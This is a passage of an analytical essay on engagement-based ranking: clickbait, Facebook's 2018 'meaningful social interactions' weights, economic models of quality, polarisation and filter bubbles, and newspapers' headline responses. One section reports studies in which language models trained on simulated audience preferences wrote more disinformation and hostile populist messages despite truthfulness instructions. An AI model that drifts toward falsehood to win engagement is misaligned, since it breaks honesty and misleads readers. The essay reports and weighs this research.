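| One-sided rant | 4 | 12 | 48 | 36 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by watch time moves it to last place, which is an improvement, but puts the rant first. The rant still ranks first with the survey, because three-quarters of its viewing comes from people who enjoyed it. Each change removed a way of tricking viewers, but neither gave the explainer an advantage over a rant that its audience likes.

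Ranking by watch time also rewards "moreish" video, which keeps people watching after they have stopped getting anything out of it (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024, *Clickbait vs. Quality*). A survey can detect this if viewers admit to regretting the time, but it can't detect one-sidedness that they like. Milli's research on Twitter, described earlier, suggests that ranking by users' stated preferences could even reinforce echo chambers.

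In 2014 Facebook began to lower the ranking of links that many people clicked but quickly abandoned, or clicked without liking or discussing. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised to other publishers, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Matias and colleagues note that Facebook announced another change in 2016, which reduced the visibility of headline styles associated with Upworthy. For this change, Facebook trained software to recognise phrases typical of headlines that withhold information or exaggerate. It extended the method to individual posts in 2017.

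Facebook had a commercial motive for this, since removing its anti-clickbait terms eventually made users less active in the experiment that Cunningham describes. Readers had also begun to tire of the style independently of Facebook's ranking. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later stories had markedly lower click rates than its early ones in tests on its own website, which didn't depend on that ranking.

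But a headline can provoke people without a curiosity gap. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes a study by Jieun Shin and colleagues of 568 Facebook headlines from 95 US news outlets. They distinguished "information bait", which withholds a key detail, from "rage bait", which uses mockery, insults or outrage to get a reaction. Software that detects information bait by looking for missing details can easily miss rage bait. A rule based on reading time may also miss it, because anger may keep people reading after they click.

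In 2016, BuzzFeed News found more than 100 pro-Trump websites run from Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. Their owners wanted ad revenue, so they copied or invented stories about the US election, posted links on Facebook, and ran ads from networks such as Google's. Some owners told reporters that they had tried left-wing material too, but that stories for Trump supporters did better on Facebook.

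The most famous false story of the 2016 US presidential campaign reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. The headline gave the whole claim, so readers who believed it could share the story without opening it. Facebook's clickbait rules covered how headlines were written and how readers behaved after clicking, but not whether a story was true. In November 2016, Google and Facebook both said they would bar fake news sites from their advertising networks, which would cut the sites' advertising income.

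Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow counted 115 false pro-Trump stories with a total of 30 million shares on Facebook, and 41 false pro-Clinton stories with 7.6 million. The average pro-Trump story was shared about 1.4 times as often as the average pro-Clinton one, so most of the difference came from the number of stories. Their list came largely from fact-checking sites, which may not have covered both kinds equally well. Allcott and Gentzkow also estimated that the average American adult had seen and remembered only about one of these stories, which suggests that publishing false stories can be profitable without reaching most voters.

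### A model of quality and clickbait

All these episodes have the same pattern: a platform picks a measure, and the people who make content find a cheap way to score well on it. Immorlica and colleagues built a model to work out what happens when everyone does this at once. Each creator makes one post and chooses two things, its quality *q* and its amount of "gaming tricks" *g*, such as clickbait or gratuitous offence. In the simplest version:

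- engagement = *q* + *g*
- creator's cost = *q* + *γg*
- user's benefit = *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*

Quality and tricks raise engagement equally, but tricks take less effort, since *γ* is less than 1. Users like quality and dislike tricks. A user's tolerance for tricks is *t*, and *α* is the value she gets from a post made without effort, such as a friend's holiday photo.

The creators first choose their posts without seeing each other's. Then a user arrives, and the platform shows her the post with the highest engagement score among those that give her a benefit of at least zero. If every post would give her a negative benefit, she looks at none of them. The creator of the post she sees earns 1, and every creator bears their own costs.

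Suppose there are two creators, *t* = 1, *α* = 1 and tricks cost nothing (*γ* = 0). Because tricks raise the score, each creator adds as many as the user will tolerate, which is *q* + 1. The user's benefit is then *q* − (*q* + 1) + 1 = 0. Since both creators use the maximum, the one with higher quality wins, and they compete as in an auction where the losers also pay.

Neither creator can settle on a fixed quality, since the rival could go slightly higher and win every time. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A creator who picks 0.4 adds tricks at a level of 1.4 and beats the rival 40 percent of the time, so she expects to earn 0.4, which equals the cost of that quality. Every other choice in the range also breaks even, so neither creator has a reason to change.

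Immorlica and colleagues compare this with two other rankings. One picks at random from the posts the user would accept, and the other ranks by quality alone. Their formulas give these averages for the post the user sees:

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

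Engagement ranking produces as much quality as quality ranking does, but tricks cancel everything users would have gained from that quality. Users would be better off with random posts made without effort. When all users are alike, this holds whenever *α*, the value of an effortless post to a user, is above zero. If that value is zero or negative, random and engagement ranking both leave users with zero benefit.

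In this model, making tricks harder lowers quality. If a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the average quality of the post the user sees drops from 0.67 to about 0.14, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The user's benefit rises, but only from 0 to about 0.08. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game them. This seems a weak basis for policy, because users gain so little from the extra quality.

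Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking if there are enough types of user with different tolerances for tricks. Tricks that suit one type drive another away, so each creator aims at a single type. A smaller audience justifies less spending on quality, and the less tolerant users also won't accept many tricks. A platform that sells ads would then be hurting its own business by ranking on engagement, although it would need a way to measure quality before it could switch, and that is difficult. Differences between users can also work in their favor, since in a version of the model based on watch time with two types of user, engagement ranking is sometimes better for users than random ranking.

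The model assumes that users can judge a post before they consume it. This fits clickbait badly, because a misleading headline works only on people who can't tell what the post contains. For YouTube thumbnails, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret the model so that a user whose benefit falls below zero quits the platform instead of skipping the video. The model also leaves out politics, so a creator can make a high-quality post for one political side only.

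Immorlica and colleagues used tweets to test the prediction that posts with more tricks should also have more quality. In Milli's Twitter survey, 1,730 people had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. Immorlica and colleagues treated anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality. Among political tweets, the correlation between anger and likes was 0.09 in the ranked feed and 0.14 in the chronological one. Among other tweets, it was 0.05 in the ranked feed and close to zero in the chronological one.

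These correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality. People may just like angry political tweets, in which case the result doesn't support the model's claim about quality. It would still be modest evidence that anger gets more engagement in politics than elsewhere. The link was at least as strong in the chronological feed, so ranking can't be the only cause.

### Quality in Reddit's politics forum

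Readers who care about quality might engage more with better articles, in which case ranking by engagement would do little harm. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) tests this on Reddit's largest politics forum, where users post news articles and argue about them. It measures engagement by comments and quality by independent ratings of each publisher's credibility.

Good posts tend to rise and attract comments, so Moehring first had to separate the effect of a post's position from the effect of its appeal. Reddit had published its ranking code, which let him recalculate each post's score and find pairs that were almost tied. Which post in a pair ranked higher was close to random. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments in the next period by 43.6 percent, and moves between lower positions had smaller effects. He used these estimates, along with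 each user's past comments, to simulate what people would see and discuss under other rankings.

Personalised engagement ranking lowered quality only for some users, so an average across all users would hide most of the damage. Users who already commented mostly on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, but those who favoured less credible publishers saw even more of their articles and commented on them more. In a separate analysis, a recommendation system trained on past comments offered most users more high-quality publishers than Reddit's own ranking did, but for an important minority it picked low-quality publishers more than half the time.

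The simulated ranking also made comments slightly more negative for the average user, and negativity increased most among users who preferred less credible publishers. It also narrowed the political range of the publishers that people engaged with, which is direct evidence of less balanced exposure. Right-leaning publishers gained the most engagement.

Moehring then estimated what it would cost to promote credible publishers:

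| Simulated ranking | Change in total comments | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Puts credible publishers first at any cost | −5.0% | The largest possible gain |
| Weighs credibility against engagement | −2.0% | Credible publishers' share of the average user's comments rises by 6.8 percentage points |

The compromise achieves more than half the possible gain in quality with less than half the loss. A platform would also lose about 2 percent by dropping personalisation altogether, which would barely improve quality. This weakens the case for laws that rely on letting users switch personalisation off.

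These are simulations of one forum, and comments are only one kind of engagement. The simulations reorder articles that users had already posted, so they leave out how creators respond to the ranking, which causes most of the harm in Immorlica's model. A ranking that favoured less credible publishers for years might encourage more of them to start up. Credibility ratings also don't measure political balance.

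### Language models tuned for engagement

Upworthy needed writers to produce its headlines and millions of real visitors to test them. One language model can now write the variants and another can simulate the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles, and 20 simulated users with different personalities chose the post they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the users' reasons.

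With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5 percent of the time. That is 7.5 percentage points above an even split, which El and Zou call a 7.5 percent boost in engagement, although the experiment involved no actual clicks. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, even though the model had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80.

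Llama went the other way. Its posts also became more popular, winning 52.4 percent of contests, but disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Training for popularity on social media therefore didn't always make posts less accurate. The results for election messages were more consistent:

| Model, trained on winning messages and users' reasons | Wins against untrained model | Populist messages | Messages with disinformation |
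|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

Before the model was trained, one of its messages for a congressional candidate described a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the message attacked the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. Critics of engagement ranking worry about this kind of shift from positive to hostile messages, although the average changes were only a few percentage points. El and Zou checked the preferences of real people only for sales pitches, where participants chose the trained model's version 56 percent of the time, so it is unknown whether voters would share the simulated audience's preference for populism.

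*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) trained one language model on the most-liked comments from real people and another on random ones. The first model wrote new comments with a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for the second. One Portuguese-language system predicted engagement with 88 percent accuracy from the text of a comment alone.

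Comments from a model trained to deny climate change had a predicted score of 1.91, compared with 3.23 for comments from a model trained to accept it. Training on extreme denial produced more detailed and heated comments and raised the predicted score to 2.37, still below the score for acceptance. Extremity therefore helped among the denial comments, but the audience's own views seem to have mattered more. The comparison did not include balanced comments.

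## Facebook's ranking of political content since 2018

By late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. In January 2018 the company changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), the chief executive promised more posts from friends and family and less non-advertising content from publishers and brands. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as a feed with more connection between people and less "consuming media in isolation". The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Zuckerberg also cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being.

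Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Most are notes and presentations by individual employees, so they show what some staff believed and measured rather than official findings.

### Points for likes, comments and reshares

An internal note from December 2017 sets out the points for the first half of 2018, which CNN's Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported:

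| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. It could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

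Staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how many more posts people wrote after getting extra likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the work looked limited, because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

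Here is an invented example with two posts that attract about the same number of interactions:

| | Explainer | Attack post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 60 |
| Emoji reactions | 10 | 80 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 40 |
| All interactions | 219 | 210 |
| Points before the closeness multiplier | 395 | 1,810 |

The attack post gets more than four times as many points as the explainer, and two-thirds of its points come from comments. Angry comments earn as many points as friendly ones. Even if everyone arguing under the attack post were a stranger, it would keep 543 points, which is still more than the explainer's full score.

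The formula rewarded some publishers' posts despite the promise to show less from them. For public pages, Facebook relied heavily on a prediction of "downstream MSI", the reactions and comments that would follow if a user reshared the post to friends. According to an internal document quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), whether a user would like a newspaper's post did not affect its ranking in this system. The newspaper had to publish something the user might reshare for friends to respond to. Mosseri, who ran News Feed, had said publicly that Facebook would boost news people shared and discussed and reduce the reach of news they only read.

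### How parties and publishers responded

In an internal note in April 2019, Facebook staff described what political parties had told them on a research trip to the European Union. Several parties complained that the 2018 change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The parties said that posts about policy no longer got much engagement, so they published more attacks. Polish parties also spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

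In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive content was going viral and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that his example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The list got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed.

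That November a Facebook researcher looked at BuzzFeed links and found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers. The researcher concluded that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

This testimony is useful but weaker than some of the press coverage implied. The 80 percent figure is one party's estimate of its own output. Politicians who run negative campaigns have an obvious reason to blame Facebook, and nobody in these accounts counted the posts before and after January 2018. The news itself could also explain the link between angry comments and clicks, since a scandal attracts both.

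A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the new ranking wasn't a "sea change", because the company already took likes, comments and shares into account. She also said that Facebook had run three tests before the launch.

Zuckerberg's account of the commercial effect also differs from the company's internal documents. In October 2021 he wrote that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that Facebook had publicised a fall in time spent in January 2018, although that fall came from earlier changes. But an internal note from November 2019 found that over 2018 MSI had increased daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both accounts may be accurate, since Facebook could have expected a loss and then made a gain.

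The gain didn't hold everywhere. By April 2018 staff had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was mixing in more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI no longer helped to increase visits. More comments and reshares brought in more money only for a while and only in some countries.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

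Ranking itself was hard to question inside Facebook. In May 2018 an employee gave a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", answered "Probably" and said that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous", according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. But employees proposed changes to particular weights, and some succeeded.

The angry reaction is the best-known case. Nieman Lab explained that Facebook had given every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like because choosing an emoji took an extra step and suggested a stronger response. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in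 stages, reaching zero in autumn 2020. A planning document shows that staff were undecided between 0 and 0.5 and had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

After the change, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall, according to documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). If that is right, Facebook had promoted angry posts for years without benefiting commercially from the extra weight. The cause would then be a poor proxy that nobody had corrected, rather than the pursuit of ad revenue. The fix was also modest. In the invented example, the attack post would still have 1,410 points if all 80 of its reactions were angry.

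In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the chains of reshares it predicted for them, after tests in which this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, then suggested extending the change to other subjects. Hagey and Horwitz reported that she told colleagues Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but wouldn't launch it if it caused a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), Facebook's engagement metric.

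An earlier proposal called "Sparing Sharing" would have reduced the influence of hyperactive users, who are often at the political extremes. Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80 percent, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), which relied on people familiar with the discussions and predates Haugen's disclosures. Facebook responded that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same company.

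### A model of the feedback loop

*Sparing Sharing* assumed that a few very active users decide what everyone else sees. Germano and colleagues modeled how that could happen even if the platform has no interest in politics and the supply of news is balanced.

Users want to know about something uncertain, such as the benefits of a vaccine. Their beliefs form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions of the available news items. One user arrives at a time:

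1. She sees a ranked list and can tell which side each item is on, but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer their own side, and everyone is somewhat more likely to click on items near the top.
2. After clicking, she sees the item's exact position. She may "highlight" it, meaning like or share it, but only if it is close to her own belief.
3. The platform adds 1 to the item's popularity for the click and a further *η* for a highlight. It then re-ranks the list for the next user.

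So an item's popularity is

popularity = clicks + *η* × highlights

and Facebook's 2018 change amounts to a rise in *η*.

The model also assumes that people with extreme beliefs highlight more. In its simplest version, the probability that a user is willing to highlight anything is 1 − exp(−*z*²/2), where *z* is her distance from the middle in standard deviations. This probability is 12 percent for someone half a standard deviation from the middle, 39 percent at one and 86 percent at two.

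Suppose 5 percent of the people who click on a moderate item highlight it, compared with 20 percent for a more extreme one. Each click is worth one point and each highlight is worth *η* points. If *η* is zero, both items get 100 points from 100 clicks. If *η* is 30, the moderate item gets 250 points and the more extreme one gets 700. The more extreme item then moves up the list, which brings it more clicks and therefore more highlights. Very extreme items benefit less because few users are close enough to agree with them. Under the simplest formula, highlighting peaks for items about 1.2 standard deviations from the middle.

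Germano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a higher *η* raises engagement, misinformation and polarization. They define misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarization as the distance between what the two sides click on. In simulations, raising *η* from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8 on the model's own scale.

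The result reverses if moderates highlight as readily as everyone else. Most users are near the middle, so their likes and shares push moderate items up. The same increase in *η* lowers misinformation to 1.7 and polarization to 1.3, and engagement still rises. A high weight on sharing is therefore harmful only when extreme users share disproportionately often.

Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study of 10 million US Facebook users in which shares of political and world news clustered at the two ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. This difference could explain why a ranking that works well for restaurant reviews can work badly for elections.

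The model's definition of misinformation is harder to accept. It assumes that the truth lies in the middle of public opinion, so extreme news items are false by definition. On a real question one side may be right, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that large asymmetries could change their results. The model also holds the news items fixed, so it leaves out any response by parties and publishers.

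### Surveys from before and after

To test the model, Germano and colleagues used surveys that asked people about their political positions. They compared how answers changed after January 2018 among people with more and less exposure to Facebook. If both groups' answers would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the new ranking.

| | Italy | United States |
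|---|---|---|
| Source | Ipsos polls, June 2017 to June 2018 | Six Pew surveys, January 2016 to July 2019 |
| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| More exposed group | People who form political opinions using the internet | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who don't | Users of other social media |
| Non-moderate before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated effect | +4.6 percentage points | +7.2 percentage points |

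In Italy, "non-moderate" included anyone who chose "left" or "right" rather than "centre", "centre-left" or "centre-right". In the US, it meant "very liberal" or "very conservative".

The Italian polls also covered affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards others. Among 14,837 respondents, this gap grew by 0.067 more in the internet group, or about 0.12 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 0.57). The figure in the article's text is 0.9 standard deviations, which doesn't match its estimates.

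These results fit the model, but many other things could have produced them. The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook. Facebook was the country's largest social network, with 34 million monthly users, but people who follow politics online also read news sites and watch videos. Italy also held a general election on 4 March 2018, in which populist parties did very well, and the effect became statistically clear only from the third month after Facebook's change. Germano and colleagues got slightly larger estimates when they dropped January to March, so the campaign itself can't be the explanation, but the election result and the fight over forming a government still could be.

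The US data identify Facebook users directly, but the surveys are irregular and span Donald Trump's election and first years in office. The comparison group is also unusual, because most Americans on social media at the time used Facebook. The margin of error is about 1 to 14 percentage points, and a less demanding version of the analysis gave a result of 4.4 points, which could be due to chance.

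Experiments during the 2020 US election changed people's feeds for three months and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short, and that changing a few users' feeds doesn't show what happens when everyone's feed changes. Clementson (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" in which some messages are rewarded, people who post learn what spreads, and the stock of messages gradually changes for everyone, including an experiment's comparison group.

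This commentary has no new data, and people could easily use its argument as an excuse to ignore experiments that find no effect. The argument needs evidence that suppliers change what they produce when the ranking changes.

### What newspapers did when Facebook cut politics

In February 2021 Facebook began tests that reduced political content for a small share of users in several countries. It said at the time that politics made up only about 6 percent of what people saw. Later that year it began giving less weight to its predictions of whether users would comment on or share political posts. On 19 July 2022 it announced that this reduced weighting had worked and that it had adopted the change.

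*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) studies how eleven large US newspapers reacted. It compares the print and online headlines of the same articles from 2017 to 2024 and links them to the newspapers' Facebook posts. It measures slant with Gentzkow and Shapiro's method, which counts partisan phrases from Congress. On average, online headlines were more negative than print ones and used more liberal language, except at The Wall Street Journal, where they were more conservative.

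Shen compared 3,202 Facebook posts from the three weeks before the announcement and the three weeks after it with their print headlines. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with a 0.71-point increase in the gap between the headline and its Facebook post. Afterwards, the increase was 0.41 points. The tone of the posts and the number of posts per day didn't change. Average views fell by about a quarter, but users who saw a post were as likely to comment on it or share it as before. Newspapers therefore seem to have reacted to the ranking rather than to a change in their readers' behaviour.

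It is less clear that the posts became more moderate. In another of Shen's regressions, an extra point of slant in the print headline was associated with an extra 0.34 points in the post before the announcement and 0.62 points after it. Posts about slanted stories therefore kept more of the print slant, which made the two versions more alike without necessarily making the posts fairer.

The measure is also crude. One New York Times article had the Facebook headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scored as strongly liberal. The print version referred to "Dismantling the Care Act", which scored as neutral, although many readers would find "dismantling" more hostile than "repeal". Of about 406,000 articles with different headlines in print and online, around 90 percent had the same slant score in both, nearly always zero.

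Shen then estimates a model of users, Facebook's ranking and newspapers. Users engage more with posts that match their politics, and also with posts that are surprising for the outlet, such as a conservative headline from a liberal paper. Before mid-2022, the ranking roughly tripled the effect of these preferences. Newspapers valued views but put no detectable value on engagement itself, so they wrote whatever the ranking would show. The study then simulates what would happen to the slant that papers added online if the ranking changed:

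| Simulated change to Facebook's ranking | Reduction in added slant |
|---|---|
| Stop weighting predicted engagement | 16% |
| Stop favouring slant beyond its effect on predicted engagement | 90% |
| Do both | 100% |

The last row is 100 percent by definition, because newspapers in the model have no other reason to add slant. The first two rows weaken the case for blaming engagement ranking, because most of the effect comes from an extra preference for slanted posts. This preference is inferred from view counts, and none of the documents described above mentions it. It may reflect signals outside the study's main measure of comments and shares, such as clicks, or people following pages they agree with. The study gives decent evidence that newspapers adjust their headlines to Facebook's policy, but its 90 percent figure depends heavily on modelling.

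### Showing less politics, then more

In February 2024, Meta extended the restrictions to Instagram and Threads, its text-based app. The two apps would stop recommending political posts from accounts that a user didn't follow, unless the user changed a setting. Posts from followed accounts could still appear. Meta planned the same control for Facebook.

The policy at least partly succeeded in removing politics. Shen's totals imply that monthly views of news posts from the media in the sample fell by about three-quarters after May 2022, while views of their other posts fell by less than a third. But a feed can lose most of its politics without becoming more balanced. Removing half the posts from each side treats both sides equally, but it would leave the nine-to-one feed in the earlier example at nine to one.

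The cuts may even have reduced views of better material the most. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that when Facebook tested a much more severe reduction in political content, views of publishers it rated as high quality fell by more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. Facebook dropped the harshest version, and political content ended up at less than 3 percent of views.

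These decisions count against the simplest form of the weak-incentive claim, since Facebook knowingly gave up engagement on political posts for years. The loss was small because politics made up so little of the feed, and the company avoided arguments with politicians and with advertisers who avoid politics. Showing less of everything political also spared Facebook most of the work of balancing it, which would have meant deciding what counts as a side and which posts treat it fairly, and then defending those decisions to both parties.

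In January 2025 Meta reversed course and announced that it would treat political posts from followed accounts like any other posts, and would recommend more politics to people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. Zuckerberg said that users had once found politics stressful but were now asking for it again. Meta would rank these posts using direct signals, such as likes, and indirect ones, such as which posts a person views. Users could also choose how much politics to see.

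The 2025 policy adjusts the amount of political content to each user's preferences but sets no target for the mix of political views. Someone who likes only one party's posts can ask for more politics and get more posts from that party. In the model by Germano and colleagues, this kind of personalization raises engagement and polarization even when moderates share as much as extreme users do.

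## Economic models of when one-sided feeds are more profitable

A filter bubble, in which users see content only from people who share their views, has a drawback for an ad-funded platform because it keeps each post from people on the other side who might have shared it. In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) modelled a platform that maximizes sharing. They found that a filter bubble produces the most sharing for articles that are probably false, while a fully mixed feed produces the most for articles that are probably true.

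### The reliability threshold

In their model, users disagree about a political question, such as which of two candidates is better qualified. A news article supports one side. Everyone can see which side it supports and can judge its reliability from the source and the headline, but nobody knows for certain whether it is true. A user who receives it has three options:

- Ignore it, which earns nothing.
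- Dislike it, for example by voting it down or calling it false in a comment. This takes some effort but is satisfying if the article really is misinformation.
- Share it. She gains if the article is true and loses if it is misinformation. She also gains a little for each person who shares it after her and loses a little for each person who dislikes it.

People tend to believe articles that agree with them, so supporters share an article, opponents dislike it and those in between ignore it. The platform knows each user's views roughly. For every article, it decides who sees whose shares to try to maximise the fraction of users who share the article.

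When the two sides are separated, an article reaches fewer people, but they share it more freely because those around them are unlikely to object. In one of the paper's worked examples, half the users are right-wing and half are left-wing, and a right-wing article has a one-in-three chance of being true. A right-wing user puts the chance at 43 percent because she already leans that way. Sharing a true article is worth 1 to her and sharing a false one is worth −1, so the expected value of sharing is −0.14. In a bubble, she shares the article because other right-wing users will re-share it, which is worth another 0.25 to her. In a mixed feed, her estimate of the article's truth is the same, but she doesn't share it because the left-wing half would dislike it, which would cancel the 0.25.

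An invented and much simplified example shows what this means for the platform. An article could go to 100 like-minded users only, or to those 100 and 100 opponents as well:

| | Shares of an unreliable article | Shares of a reliable article |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed feed | 25 | 85 |

In the mixed feed, opponents' dislikes deter people from sharing the unreliable article. Opponents find little to object to in the reliable article, and some of them share it too.

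Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform does best by splitting users into two groups with no links between them when an article's reliability is below a single threshold, and by connecting everyone when it is above. This result requires the platform to identify users' politics quite precisely. With cruder information, the best arrangement for unreliable articles may be to separate the groups only partly.

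The threshold rises as users' beliefs become more polarized, so bubbles become profitable for more articles. It also rises when articles are more divisive, meaning that people with different politics disagree more about whether the articles are true.

In this model, the most profitable feed is therefore balanced only for reliable news, which the platform shows to both sides. A user on the far left sees every left-wing article, however dubious, but sees right-wing articles only if they are reliable. If the platform in the invented example had to use the same feed for all articles, the mixed feed would be more profitable when more than about 58 percent of them were reliable.

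### Moderate reliability, sensational stories and rival platforms

*AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) extends this work to elections. In the model, filter bubbles push voters apart, and the parties then move apart to follow them. Voters are most polarized when articles are moderately reliable, not when they are least reliable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Suppose a right-wing reader is 75 percent sure that the right-wing candidate is better, and a left-wing reader gives that a 25 percent chance. A true article always supports the better candidate, and a false one is no better than a coin toss. With an invented threshold at 50 percent, one article changes their beliefs as follows:

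| Chance that the article is true | What readers see | Right-wing reader's belief | Left-wing reader's belief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article | Nothing | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 20% | An article for their own side | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 45% | An article for their own side | 89% | 11% | 78 |
| 90% | The same right-wing article | 98% | 86% | 12 |

Readers discount the least reliable article, so it barely changes their views. The article at 45 percent is credible enough to persuade people but still doubtful enough that the platform shows it only to one side. At 90 percent, both sides see the same article and their views move closer together.

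Making an article more sensational without changing its reliability makes a bubble less likely. In the invented example, the bubble contains only 100 people, so it can produce at most 100 shares, while the mixed feed could produce 200. If people want to share a story badly enough, they may do so despite their fear of criticism, and the platform then gets more shares by showing it to everyone. In practice, sensational stories are often unreliable, which makes a bubble more likely. The 2024 article suggests that this combination of sensationalism and unreliability may explain why false news often travels faster than true news, even though attentive users don't usually share stories from unreliable sources.

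Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that also earns its money from engagement has the same reason to put unreliable articles in bubbles.

### Whether criticism deters sharing

The main result depends on dislikes discouraging people from sharing. If users didn't mind criticism, a mixed feed would do at least as well as a bubble for every article, since it reaches the same supporters and some opponents too. Evidence that people share just as much, or more, after hostile reactions would therefore contradict the result.

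The evidence for the assumption is mixed. *The Economics of Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2024) describes a supporting study, which fitted a model of news sharing to experimental data and found that concern for reputation mattered more than the wish to persuade others or signal a party allegiance. But the paper also cites research on Reddit in which downvotes (dislikes) led people to post more. Approval does encourage posting, but only moderately. In an experiment on Facebook, doubling the likes and comments that users received raised their number of posts by about 7 percent.

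Facebook's 2018 ranking is a more serious problem for the model, which counts only shares as engagement and assumes that an article stops spreading when someone dislikes it. Under Facebook's points system, a hostile five-word comment could earn a post as many points as a significant reshare. Suppose opponents in the invented mixed feed leave 40 angry comments under the unreliable article, and each counts as much as a share. The mixed feed then scores 65, compared with the bubble's 60. Users would see posts from both sides, but much of what they saw would be hostile argument. A platform that rewards comments heavily may therefore have a weaker reason to build filter bubbles than one that rewards only shares.

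The model also assumes that users know how the platform distributes their posts, so a user in a bubble knows that it is safe to share a doubtful article. Most people have only a vague idea of who will see a post, although they may learn from the replies.

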